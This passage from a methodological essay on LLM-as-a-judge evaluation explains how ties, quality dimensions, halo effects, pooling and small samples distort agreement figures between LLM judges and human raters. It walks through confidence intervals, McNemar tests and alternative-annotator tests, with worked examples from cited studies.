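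A threshold also makes ties inconsistent, since translation A can tie with B, and B with C, even though the gap between A and C is large enough to count. The same threshold applies everywhere on the scale, although a difference of 0.04 may mean more between two poor translations than between two good ones. The researchers tried relative differences instead of absolute ones and found little change. They also concede that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer than the alternatives.

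Even after calibration, the best metric scored only seven points higher than the dummy that called every pair a tie. When ties are this common, a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of whether a metric can rank the remaining pairs.

### Precision and recall for ties

The remedy is to measure ties and rankings separately. *Precision* is the share of a judge's ties that people also called, and *recall* is the share of people's ties that the judge found:

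tie precision = *T*<sub>hm</sub>/(*T*<sub>hm</sub> + *T*<sub>m</sub>),

tie recall = *T*<sub>hm</sub>/(*T*<sub>hm</sub> + *T*<sub>h</sub>).

The same can be done for winners:

winner precision = *C*/(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>h</sub>),

winner recall = *C*/(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>m</sub>).

On the forty pairs, the LLM judge called four ties and the person agreed with one, so tie precision is 25%. The person called 12 ties, so tie recall is 1/12, or 8.3%. The LLM judge picked a winner in 36 pairs and the person in 28, and they picked the same winner in 20. Winner precision is therefore 20/36, or 55.6%, and winner recall is 20/28, or 71.4%. Both winner figures appeared earlier as ways of counting agreement.

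Tie precision should be compared with chance. The person tied on 30% of all pairs, so four ties placed at random would match the person's about 1.2 times on average. The LLM judge's four ties matched once, which is no better than chance, but four ties are far too few to show that its ties are meaningless.

GPT-4.1's ties on Search Arena were much more informative. Visitors called a tie in about 32% of all battles, but in about 65% of those that GPT-4.1 called ties. Its recall was low, however, as it called a tie in only about 9% of the battles that visitors did. A judge with high precision and low recall recognises some equal pairs but calls too few ties, which a milder instruction or a score threshold might correct. If precision is no better than chance, calling more ties would not help.

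## Agreement on each quality dimension

The forty verdicts in the running example all concern coherence. To find out whether the LLM judge can also assess relevance or originality, a researcher has the person and the LLM judge compare the same pairs again on each of those qualities. The verdicts on each quality go into a separate three-by-three table with its own agreement figure.

Researchers have to specify in the question whether more of a quality is better, since a more detailed reply may be better or worse depending on the reader. In some studies judges choose the text that is better on a quality, while in others they choose the text that has more of it and whether more is better is decided later.

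### Why the figures are hard to compare

Suppose the person and the LLM judge now compare the forty pairs for relevance. Most of the texts answer the prompt, so the person calls a tie on 24 pairs.

| Person's verdict on relevance | LLM judge: X better | LLM judge: Y better | LLM judge: tie | Pairs in row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X better | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Y better | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Tie | 12 | 10 | 2 | 24 |

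On relevance, the LLM judge and the person pick the same winner on 12 pairs and opposite winners on 3, so non-tie agreement is 80%, the same as for coherence. The judge also finds the same share of the person's ties, 2 of 24 compared with 1 of 12 for coherence. Yet exact agreement falls from 52.5% to 35%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, falls from 0.27 to 0.15, because the person calls more ties on relevance and the judge usually misses ties.

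Non-tie agreement avoids that problem but covers only 15 pairs for relevance, compared with 25 for coherence. Those 15 may also be easier to judge, because the difference in relevance was large enough for the person to notice.

Base rates also differ between dimensions. If system X writes much longer answers, it may win 90% of human comparisons on level of detail but only half on politeness. A judge that always picks X would then look excellent on detail, with 90% agreement, but would agree with humans only half the time on politeness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the same warning about raw agreement on safety criteria. It found relatively high agreement among LLM judges on explicit signals, such as whether a response refuses a request, and less on other criteria.

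People also agree with each other more on some qualities than on others. Suppose two people agree on 85% of non-tie pairs when judging grammar but on 60% when judging originality. By the same calculation as for MT-Bench, the best possible judge would agree with one person about 92% of the time on grammar and 72% on originality. An LLM judge with 80% agreement on grammar and 70% on originality is therefore much closer to the limit on originality, even though it agrees with people less often there.

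### A quality the models could not judge

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message, as an alternative to deleting it. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, November 2026) tested whether twelve open-weight models could judge such replies as experts do. Each model received two human-written replies to the same message and either chose the better one on a single dimension or called a tie.

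Relevance meant how well the reply addressed the message, and coherence meant whether the reply made specific, connected arguments against the message. On aggressiveness, the less confrontational reply counted as better. Suitableness meant that someone could post the reply without editing it. The researchers tried three prompts: a definition of the dimension, the definition with examples, and the definition with guiding questions. With twelve models, this gave 36 configurations per dimension.

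The table gives the best kappa among the 36 and the highest kappa that random guessing would normally reach. The last column shows results for Qwen 2.5 72B with the simplest prompt.

| Dimension | Pairs | Ties among reference labels | Best kappa | Limit for random guessing | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coherence | 450 | 50% | 0.245 | 0.065 | 0.245 |
| Relevance | 441 | 52% | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.104 |
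| Aggressiveness | 263 | 49% | 0.159 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| Suitableness | 447 | 54% | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

On suitableness, no configuration did better than random guessing could. On the other three dimensions, 63 of 108 did.

The kappas look low even for coherence, but the ties account for much of that. Let *w* be the share of pairs on which the reference labels name a winner, split evenly between the two positions. A judge that never calls a tie and finds a share *a* of those winners has

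κ = *w*(*a* − 1/2)/(1 − *w*/2).

For coherence, *w* is 0.50, so a judge that never called a tie would have a kappa of only 0.34 even if it found every winner. If Qwen never called a tie, its kappa of 0.245 would mean that it found 87% of the winners. By the same calculation, it would have found 67% on relevance, 59% on aggressiveness and 50% on suitableness. The order of the dimensions stays the same, but the kappa of 0.245 understates how useful such a judge would be on coherence.

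The ties are doubtful because the experts never compared the replies. They had rated each reply separately for an earlier data set, and Alali and colleagues gave the win to the reply with the better rating and recorded a tie when the ratings were equal. On coherence, 95% of the replies had received a 1 or a 2 on a five-point scale, so many ties were unavoidable. An expert who saw two tied replies together might well have preferred one. The researchers accept that their results do not show how well the models would match preferences from direct comparisons.

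Labels made from ratings may also favour judges that score each reply separately. Qwen's kappa for coherence rose from 0.245 to 0.353 when it scored each reply instead of comparing pairs, and the researchers converted its scores by the same rule. One likely reason is that separate scores produce many ties, as the experts' ratings did. Across all configurations, though, neither separate scoring nor direct comparison was significantly better. Several models gave almost every reply the lowest score, which turned every pair into a tie and made kappa zero.

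The dimension with the highest agreement also depended on how the researchers paired the replies. In a second test, with up to 7,047 pairs per dimension, the two replies answered different messages about the same group of people. The best kappa for coherence fell from 0.245 to 0.059, while the best for aggressiveness fell only from 0.159 to 0.130. Perhaps a hostile tone is recognisable in any reply, whereas the strength of an argument depends on what it answers. Seven configurations beat random guessing on suitableness in this test, but with so many pairs they only needed a kappa above 0.017, and the best reached 0.042.

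The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B was the model closest to the experts on average when both replies answered the same message. Its mean kappa was 0.39 with the other eleven models and 0.11 with the experts. On coherence, its kappa was 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts. Ties could explain part of that gap, because two models that rarely call ties can reach a high kappa with each other but not with labels that are half ties.

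They cannot explain the result for suitableness. OLMo and Qwen reached a kappa of 0.75 with each other when they had the guiding questions, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was −0.01. The models evidently shared an idea of a suitable reply that had little to do with the experts' ratings. A researcher who only checked one model against another would have concluded that suitableness was easy to judge.

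All twelve models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out closed models so that others could repeat the work. The kappas are therefore a poor guide to current LLM judges. The problems with the labels, however, would affect newer models just as much.

### Nearly the same score on three dimensions

Two of the same researchers had earlier found almost no difference between dimensions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) used 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs of them on three dimensions. Logical quality is whether the reasons support the conclusion, rhetorical quality is whether the argument would persuade its audience, and dialectical quality is whether it helps to resolve the disagreement.

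Twelve open-weight models judged the same pairs. Llama 3.3 70B with three sample verdicts in its prompt came closest to the crowdworkers:

| Dimension | Human ties | Llama's ties | Exact agreement | Published kappa | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical | 14.4% | 3.8% | 53.0% | 0.493 | 0.19 |
| Rhetorical | 17.6% | 0.6% | 52.8% | 0.493 | 0.20 |
| Dialectical | 15.6% | 1.4% | 53.0% | 0.494 | 0.19 |

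The published kappas cannot come from the ordinary formula, which gives about zero both for random guesses and for always choosing the most common label. The published kappas for these are about 0.29 and 0.41 to 0.44, respectively. The last column applies the ordinary formula to the published agreement and label shares. Even these values may be slightly too high, because the study's random guesses matched 36% of the labels instead of the expected third.

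Mistral 22B shows how misleading the published kappa can be. With the simplest prompt, it chose the second argument in about 90% of pairs, and its ranking of the arguments correlated slightly negatively with the human ranking. Its published kappa was still 0.38, whereas the ordinary formula gives about 0.06.

The kappa of 0.49 on arguments is twice the best result on counterspeech, and the recalculated 0.19 is slightly below that result. Neither comparison means much, because the two sets of labels have such different tie rates. The argument study also supports the calculation above for Qwen 2.5 72B, since the model called ties on only 4% to 12% of pairs with the simplest prompt.

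The researchers also fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts, treating each argument as a competitor. Llama's scores correlated moderately with the human ones (Kendall's tau 0.33, Pearson 0.47, Spearman 0.48). Each argument appeared in only about 22 comparisons per dimension, so both sets of scores are noisy, which lowers the correlations.

Ocampo and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that the three dimensions are equally difficult. That is hard to establish because only one crowdworker judged each pair. If crowdworkers agree with each other less about dialectical quality than about logic, 53% would be a better result on dialectical quality than on logic.

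Llama might also have given similar verdicts regardless of which dimension the prompt named. In the simplest prompt, the three questions differed only in whether they asked which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger. Llama chose the second argument on 31.4% of pairs for logic and 47.2% for rhetoric, so its verdicts on these two dimensions differed for at least 15.8% of pairs. These totals do not show whether it changed its verdict on the right pairs.

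### When qualities pull in opposite directions

Dimensions are easiest to tell apart when a text improves on one and gets worse on another. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those the same model wrote before training. Three experts compared the two plans for each of 100 research goals. They had 45 minutes per comparison, answered five separate questions and gave each plan an overall score.

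| Criterion | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---:|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The experts noticed both changes, which the overall 70% does not show.

Because the win rates differ this much between criteria, the same raw agreement gives a different kappa for each one. If a judge had the experts' win rates and agreed with them on 75% of goals, its kappa would be 0.29 on requirements and 0.49 on clarity.

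Two judges with equal raw agreement on a single question can have different kappas. On the full set of 685 goals, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's plan 51.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.0%. If each matched the experts on 75% of goals, Claude's kappa would be about 0.49 and Gemini's 0.34. Goel and colleagues instead measured the kappa between the majority verdict of three LLM judges and the experts' consensus, which was 0.297.

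That consensus was uncertain, so no judge could score very high against it. The three experts were unanimous on only 33 goals, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. If each expert had preferred the trained model 70% of the time, whatever the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Equal overall scores may hide some agreement, but the experts do not seem to have agreed much about which goals were exceptions to the general preference for the trained model.

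### Spillover between dimensions

A reader who likes a text may think well of everything about it. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. In a head-to-head comparison, a judge with a strong halo effect picks its overall favourite as the winner on coherence, relevance and originality.

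Ordinary agreement figures can hide the fact that a judge is repeating its verdict on one dimension when asked about another. Suppose that on 80 of 100 pairs, people prefer the same text for coherence and for originality. A judge that always agrees with people about coherence, and gives the same verdict for originality, agrees with them about originality on 80% of pairs without having considered it. On the 20 pairs where people's two verdicts conflict, its agreement on originality is zero. The simplest test is therefore to report agreement on those pairs separately, though a small study may have few of them.

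An experiment can test for spillover more directly. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a model rates one attribute of something twice, the second time with an unrelated attribute described as good or bad. If the rating moves in the direction of the description, the model shows a halo effect. A researcher could add a friendly closing line to the curt notice about the water supply and ask again which of the two notices is more complete. The line contains no information about the water, so it should not change the verdict.

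A third approach measures how often an LLM judge picks the same winner on two dimensions and compares that rate with the rate for human judges. The LLM's rate alone proves little, because a well-written text is often good in several ways.

Most of the published evidence comes from ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work in which LLM judges confused distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve LLM judges score essays on several traits and estimated *residual halo*, the correlation between trait scores that remains after accounting for real differences between the essays. Residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

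It is unclear whether human raters do better. Values for the same raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they calibrated the human and LLM scores together. The researchers conclude that comparisons between differently calibrated studies, including the one they had planned, can't be interpreted.

LLM judges can judge some qualities separately in head-to-head comparisons. Goel and colleagues had LLM judges compare plans from a smaller trained model with plans from a version trained without goal-specific criteria. The first model's plans won 85% of comparisons on soundness but only 16% on feasibility, which would not happen if the judges picked their overall favourite on every quality.

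The same model won 98% of comparisons overall and 75% on feasibility against a third version, whose plans were far worse. The win rates don't show whether those plans were actually less feasible or whether their general weakness influenced the feasibility judgments.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of separate verdicts, leaves a similar doubt. It had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute and each order of the responses. The judges chose which response had more of each attribute and, in another call, which was better overall. The main results exclude two small models that chose the second response about 80% of the time.

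Two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they had chosen the same overall winner and on 85.9% when they had chosen different ones. These figures cover only comparisons on which both judges gave the same answer in both orders. The size of the drop depends on the attribute:

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when overall winners differ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
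| Originality | 85.4% | 81.9% |
| Relevance | 92.9% | 80.8% |
| Coherence | 90.7% | 79.3% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |

Spillover would produce this pattern, because a judge can easily rate its favourite response as more accurate but is unlikely to misjudge which response is longer. But judges could equally be choosing different winners because they disagree about the facts. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that changes one quality and holds the others fixed.

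Asking about each dimension in a separate call is a common precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for its main results, citing the halo effect, and gives its LLM judges all the criteria at once only to make them comparable with another type of model. Separate calls stop a judge's earlier answers from influencing later ones, but a good first impression of the text can still influence every answer.

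### Pooling dimensions

Combining verdicts on several dimensions into one percentage can hide the result on each dimension. In the research-plan study, the plain average of the trained model's five win rates is 61%, which does not represent any of the five well.

Pooling agreement across quality dimensions can rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose a person chooses a winner on 100 pairs for coherence and 100 for originality, and two LLM judges call ties on different pairs. For each LLM judge, the table includes only the pairs on which that judge also chose a winner.

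| | Coherence | Originality | Pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge P | 81 of 90 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 87 of 100 (87%) |
| Judge Q | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

Q agrees with the person more often than P does on both dimensions, yet P is 12 points ahead when the dimensions are pooled. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because P called a tie on 90 of the originality pairs, so its pooled figure comes mostly from coherence, the easier dimension. Averaging the two dimensions equally would put Q ahead, 82.5% to 75%, but would give P's ten originality verdicts as much weight as its ninety coherence verdicts.

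The same weighting affects *JudgeProfile*. For each pair of judges, Cao and colleagues pool every attribute comparison on which both gave a stable answer, meaning the same definite answer in both orders. Attributes that often produce stable answers count for more. On average, two judges both gave a stable answer on verbosity for 56% of response pairs, but on internal consistency for only 10%. Agreement was 96.5% on verbosity and 78.5% on internal consistency. Pooling these two attributes gives about 94%, while averaging them equally gives 87.5%.

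For individual response pairs, the researchers pool over judges as well:

pooled agreement = (pairs of judges that agree, summed over attributes)/(all pairs of judges with stable answers, summed over attributes).

If 19 judges have stable answers on one attribute and all agree, they contribute 171 agreeing pairs. If only two judges have stable answers on another attribute and they disagree, they contribute one disagreeing pair. Pooling the pairs gives 171/172, or 99.4% agreement, while averaging the agreement rates of the two attributes gives 50%. Cao and colleagues give both formulas.

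Their main finding is a "hidden consensus", in which judges agree about the qualities of two responses even when they disagree about which is better. For example, on a question about home workouts, eight judges preferred the first response and eleven the second, but all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 with a stable answer found the first more insightful.

How general that consensus is depends heavily on counting only stable answers. The first two rows of the table include only pairs on which both judges chose an overall winner and shared at least one usable attribute answer.

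| Method of counting | Overall preference | Attributes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement, stable attribute answers only | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, first attribute answer only | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Kappa, with "no stable answer" as a third category | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Agreement on attributes is almost 14 points higher than agreement on the overall winner when only stable answers count. The advantage disappears with a single answer per attribute, and it reverses when missing answers count as their own category. The stable answers cover only about 30% of the possible attribute comparisons. The judges gave their overall verdict only once, in one order, so the researchers could not filter out unstable verdicts as they did for attributes. Part of the gap therefore comes from filtering the attribute answers but not the overall verdicts.

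Cao and colleagues report these checks and limit their claim to attributes on which both judges give stable answers. The consensus on those attributes is real and useful, but 90.7% is not the chance that two judges will agree when asked about an attribute once.

This agreement is also among LLMs. A smaller test with seven people found 92.3% agreement on attributes and 62.1% on the overall winner, but the researchers had picked the 23 cases, and models had disagreed on almost all of them. The researchers also asked about only two or three attributes per case. On the two control cases, people agreed on the overall winner every time and on the attributes 84.7% of the time.

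Judges can agree on many attributes and still choose different winners, because they give the attributes different importance. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had at least 20 stable attributes in common and agreed on all of them, they still chose different overall winners in 14.5% of cases.

The researchers then stopped counting every attribute equally and learned a weight for each from reference labels, some from people and some from AI judges or benchmarks. With these weights, an average judge's attribute verdicts predicted the reference winner on 72.0% of new pairs, compared with 66.5% for the judge's overall verdict. Weighting improved on the overall verdict for all 21 judges. In a test on three of the data sets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

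Weights that work for one use may not work for another. Choosing the wordier response matched the reference label 79% of the time in one data set and 27% in another.

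## What a small number of pairs can show

Small studies often report agreement as a percentage without indicating how much of it could be luck. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### Thirty pairs of stories

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write worse stories when their instructions arrive a little at a time. They compared an LLM judge with people on 30 pairs of stories. The same model wrote both stories in a pair, one from complete instructions and one from instructions spread over five to nine turns. One person judged each pair without knowing which story was which. The LLM judge agreed with the person on 63.3% of pairs about which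 story followed the instructions better, but on 40.0% about which was better creative writing.

The judges could rate either story "clearly better" or "slightly better", or call a tie. The paper calls its measure "directional agreement" but does not define it. If each pair counts as either a match or a mismatch, 63.3% can only be 19 out of 30, because no smaller total gives that percentage. Ties therefore stayed in the total, though it is unclear whether a pair counted as agreement when both judges called it a tie. The 40.0% is presumably 12 out of 30.

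A *confidence interval* shows which true agreement rates are compatible with such a result. For an observed share *p* of *n* pairs, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 out of 30, this is (0.633 + 0.064 ± 0.184)/1.128, or about 46% to 78%. For 12 out of 30, it is about 25% to 58%.

So the judge may agree with people about instruction-following on fewer than half of such pairs or on more than three quarters. If neither the judge nor the person ever called a tie, coin flips would match the person on 19 or more pairs about 10% of the time. Singh and colleagues also give a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the five-point scale. It was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078 for creative quality. The kappa for instructions is somewhat better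 evidence that the judge could recognise when a text followed them, but the kappas have no intervals either.

When the two stories swapped places, the judge kept its preference on 83.3% of pairs for creative quality and 76.7% for instructions. It was slightly more consistent on creative quality, where it agreed with people less, so inconsistency does not explain the low agreement there.

### Choosing an interval

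The more familiar textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. It fails badly for small samples. If a judge agrees with a person on 10 pairs out of 10, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to their stated coverage.

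The Bayesian interval starts by treating every agreement rate as equally likely. After *k* matches in *n* pairs, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 19 out of 30, this again gives about 45% to 78%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, here about 44% to 80%. With this few pairs, any of the three is much better than the textbook formula, and it hardly matters which one is used.

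### How ties shrink the sample

In the forty-pair example, the 80% non-tie agreement on coherence comes from only 25 pairs, so its interval runs from 61% to 91%. The same agreement on all 40 pairs would have given an interval of 65% to 90%. The 80% on relevance comes from only 15 pairs, and its interval runs from 55% to 93%.

Kappa is no more precise. For exact agreement on coherence it was 0.27, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.51 by the usual large-sample approximation. Agreement could therefore be barely better than chance or moderately good.

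### Comparing two dimensions

The overlap between the intervals for instructions and creative quality in Singh and colleagues' study does not settle whether the judge was better at one than at the other. Both percentages come from the same 30 pairs, so they should be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which the judge matched the person on one question but not the other. If the judge matched on instructions alone in *b* pairs and on creative quality alone in *c* pairs, the test gives the probability that *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven.

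The published totals give *b* − *c* = 7 but not the individual values of *b* and *c*. The table shows four possible combinations. The exact test is too cautious, so the last column uses its "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half weight. Arawjo recommends this version for small samples.

| Matched on both | Instructions only | Quality only | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
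| 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 11 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The same two percentages can therefore be fairly strong evidence of a difference or almost no evidence of one. If matches on the two questions were unrelated, about 8 pairs would match on both, and the difference would not be significant. The four counts were not reported, although they would fit on one line.

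### The best of several dimensions

A study that reports many dimensions gives luck more chances. Suppose a judge flips a coin on 30 pairs without ties. It matches the person on 20 or more pairs about 5% of the time. With four independent dimensions, the chance that this happens on at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.049)⁴ ≈ 18%.

On average, the coin-flipping judge would show about 59% agreement on its best dimension, and its best and worst dimensions would be almost 19 points apart. A paper could easily present that gap as evidence that the judge is good at assessing relevance and poor at assessing originality.

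Keeping the overall risk of a false success at 5% requires a threshold of about 1.25% for each of the four dimensions. With 30 pairs, this raises the required number of matches from 20 to 22 (73%). The correction is too strict if the dimensions are related, as they usually are, because four dimensions with identical verdicts would amount to one test. Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for samples of at least 30 when tests are strongly correlated, since it estimates the correlation from the data instead of assuming the worst case. Naming one main dimension before collecting the verdicts is simpler and avoids the problem.

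Results for subgroups are also uncertain because each subgroup contains so few pairs. Singh and colleagues used 30 pairs, five in each of six genres. Even if the LLM judge had agreed with the person on all five mysteries, the confidence interval for their agreement rate would have run from 57% to 100%.

### Verdicts that share a prompt

All the calculations above assume that each verdict is independent of the others. Many studies break this assumption by comparing several systems on each prompt. Four systems give six pairs per prompt, so ten prompts give 60 verdicts. If a prompt is ambiguous, the LLM judge and the person may disagree on all six of its pairs. Each answer also appears in three pairs, so misunderstanding one answer affects three verdicts.

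If each prompt supplies *m* verdicts, and the matches within a prompt have a correlation of *r*, then *n* verdicts carry about as much information as

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 60 verdicts are worth only 24. If 48 of them match, the usual Wilson interval is 68% to 88%, but an interval based on 24 verdicts is 60% to 91%.

Larger studies are affected too. Zheng and colleagues' 85% non-tie agreement on the first turn of MT-Bench comes from 859 comparisons but only 80 questions. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Even a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons on the same question would raise it to about 3.4.

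Researchers seldom know *r* in advance, but they can resample by prompt:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study used, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Keep all the verdicts on each drawn prompt together, and calculate the agreement.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

Singh and colleagues did this for their main results, which compare average scores across 160 tasks. They drew tasks 10,000 times, keeping the six models' results for each task together.

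The method is much less reliable with ten prompts, because the bootstrap then has only ten independent units to resample. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of questions grouped by topic, the standard correction for groups also gave poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that estimated how much the groups differed came close to the right coverage. For the same effort, using more prompts with fewer systems per prompt would usually be better.

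### More pairs or more raters

Three people's verdicts on each of 30 pairs are not 90 independent observations either. If the LLM judge makes an odd choice on a pair, it will probably disagree with all three people at once. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula above gives an effective sample size of 45. Using 90 pairs with one person each would give a more precise estimate of how often the judge agrees with a random person.

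When only one person rates each pair, a study can't measure how often people agree with each other, so it has no human figure to compare with the judge's percentage. In a separate part of Singh and colleagues' study, three people scored the same 100 stories on five qualities. They gave identical scores only 30% to 39% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. If people agree this little about overall quality too, even a perfect judge might not agree with the rater much more than 40% of the time.

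*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for unreliable human labels when their error rates are known and the human and LLM errors are independent, but the correction also magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that each person gives the majority view 70% of the time. The judge's 63.3% agreement with one person then corresponds to 83% agreement with the majority view. The correction divides by 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which makes the interval two and a half times as wide. It would run from 39% to beyond 100%, so we could learn almost nothing about the judge from the data.

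A sensible compromise is to have one person judge most pairs and two or three people judge a random subset. The subset measures agreement between people, and the remaining pairs keep the main estimate precise.

The number of pairs should depend on the precision the study needs. For a 95% margin of *h* on an agreement rate of *p*, the approximate number of independent pairs is 3.84*p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²:

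| Expected agreement | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 90 | 350 | 970 |
| 80% | 60 | 250 | 680 |

These counts exclude ties. At the tie rates in the forty-pair example, getting 250 non-tied pairs would require about 400 pairs in total for coherence and about 670 for relevance. Data sets of this size exist for creative writing. LitBench, which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built from Reddit stories, has 2,480 test pairs. The best off-the-shelf judge tested on it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of them. The margin of error is less than two percentage points if the pairs are independent.

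### Can the LLM stand in for a rater?

An interval estimates how often a judge agrees with people, but not whether that is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a yes-or-no test of whether adding the LLM is as good as recruiting another person. The test needs at least three people, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer text X, Cem calls a tie, and the LLM prefers X. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the LLM match the other two. When Cem is left out, the LLM matches both Ana and Ben and Cem matches neither, so the LLM does better. When Ana is left out, she and the LLM both match Ben but not Cem, so they do equally well, which counts for both. Over all items, the test computes the share on which the LLM did at least as well as Ana and the share on which Ana did at least as well as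 the LLM.

The LLM beats Ana if its share is significantly higher than hers minus a margin. The margin allows for the LLM's lower cost and is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several related tests.

None of six LLMs passed the formal test on a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons with expert labels, even with the most generous margin. GPT-4o did at least as well as a random expert on 77% of items but beat none of the three experts in the test. On the SummEval summaries, none passed overall with a plain prompt, but most passed on coherence and relevance separately and failed on consistency and fluency. All six models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results for separate dimensions are more useful as a warning than as a guide to how current judges perform.

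The original test needs the same people to judge many of the same items, which crowdsourced comparisons rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the LLM's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if the replacement reliably keeps the increase in disagreement to 10% or less. If the human alpha is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so alpha may fall by at most 0.072.

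They tested 18 LLMs on 20 data sets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each LLM, the number rose to 95. Part of that rise could be luck, just as the best of several dimensions can look good by chance.

In simulations with four possible labels, about 100 items were often enough. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the LLMs that were better than the human judges, and with 200 it accepted 98%. Tasks with only two labels need more items, so head-to-head comparisons, which have two or three possible verdicts, may need more than 100 pairs.

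The test means little if people hardly agree with each other. A judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold. The originality scores in Singh and colleagues' study, with an alpha of 0.04, would also be below it.

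### Why a good judge still needs correcting

Even a judge that passes such a test may favour one system. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of verdicts can misstate a system's win rate by up to 15 points in either direction. That level of agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems whose win rates are more than 30 points apart.

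Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good and the judge was biased. Tests on the judge's uncorrected results often found a difference that did not exist. For scores from 1 to 5, this risk was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias is easier to detect when the judge makes few random errors. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

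### Combining many LLM verdicts with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human verdicts to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. The LLM judges every pair, and people judge a random sample. In its simplest form,

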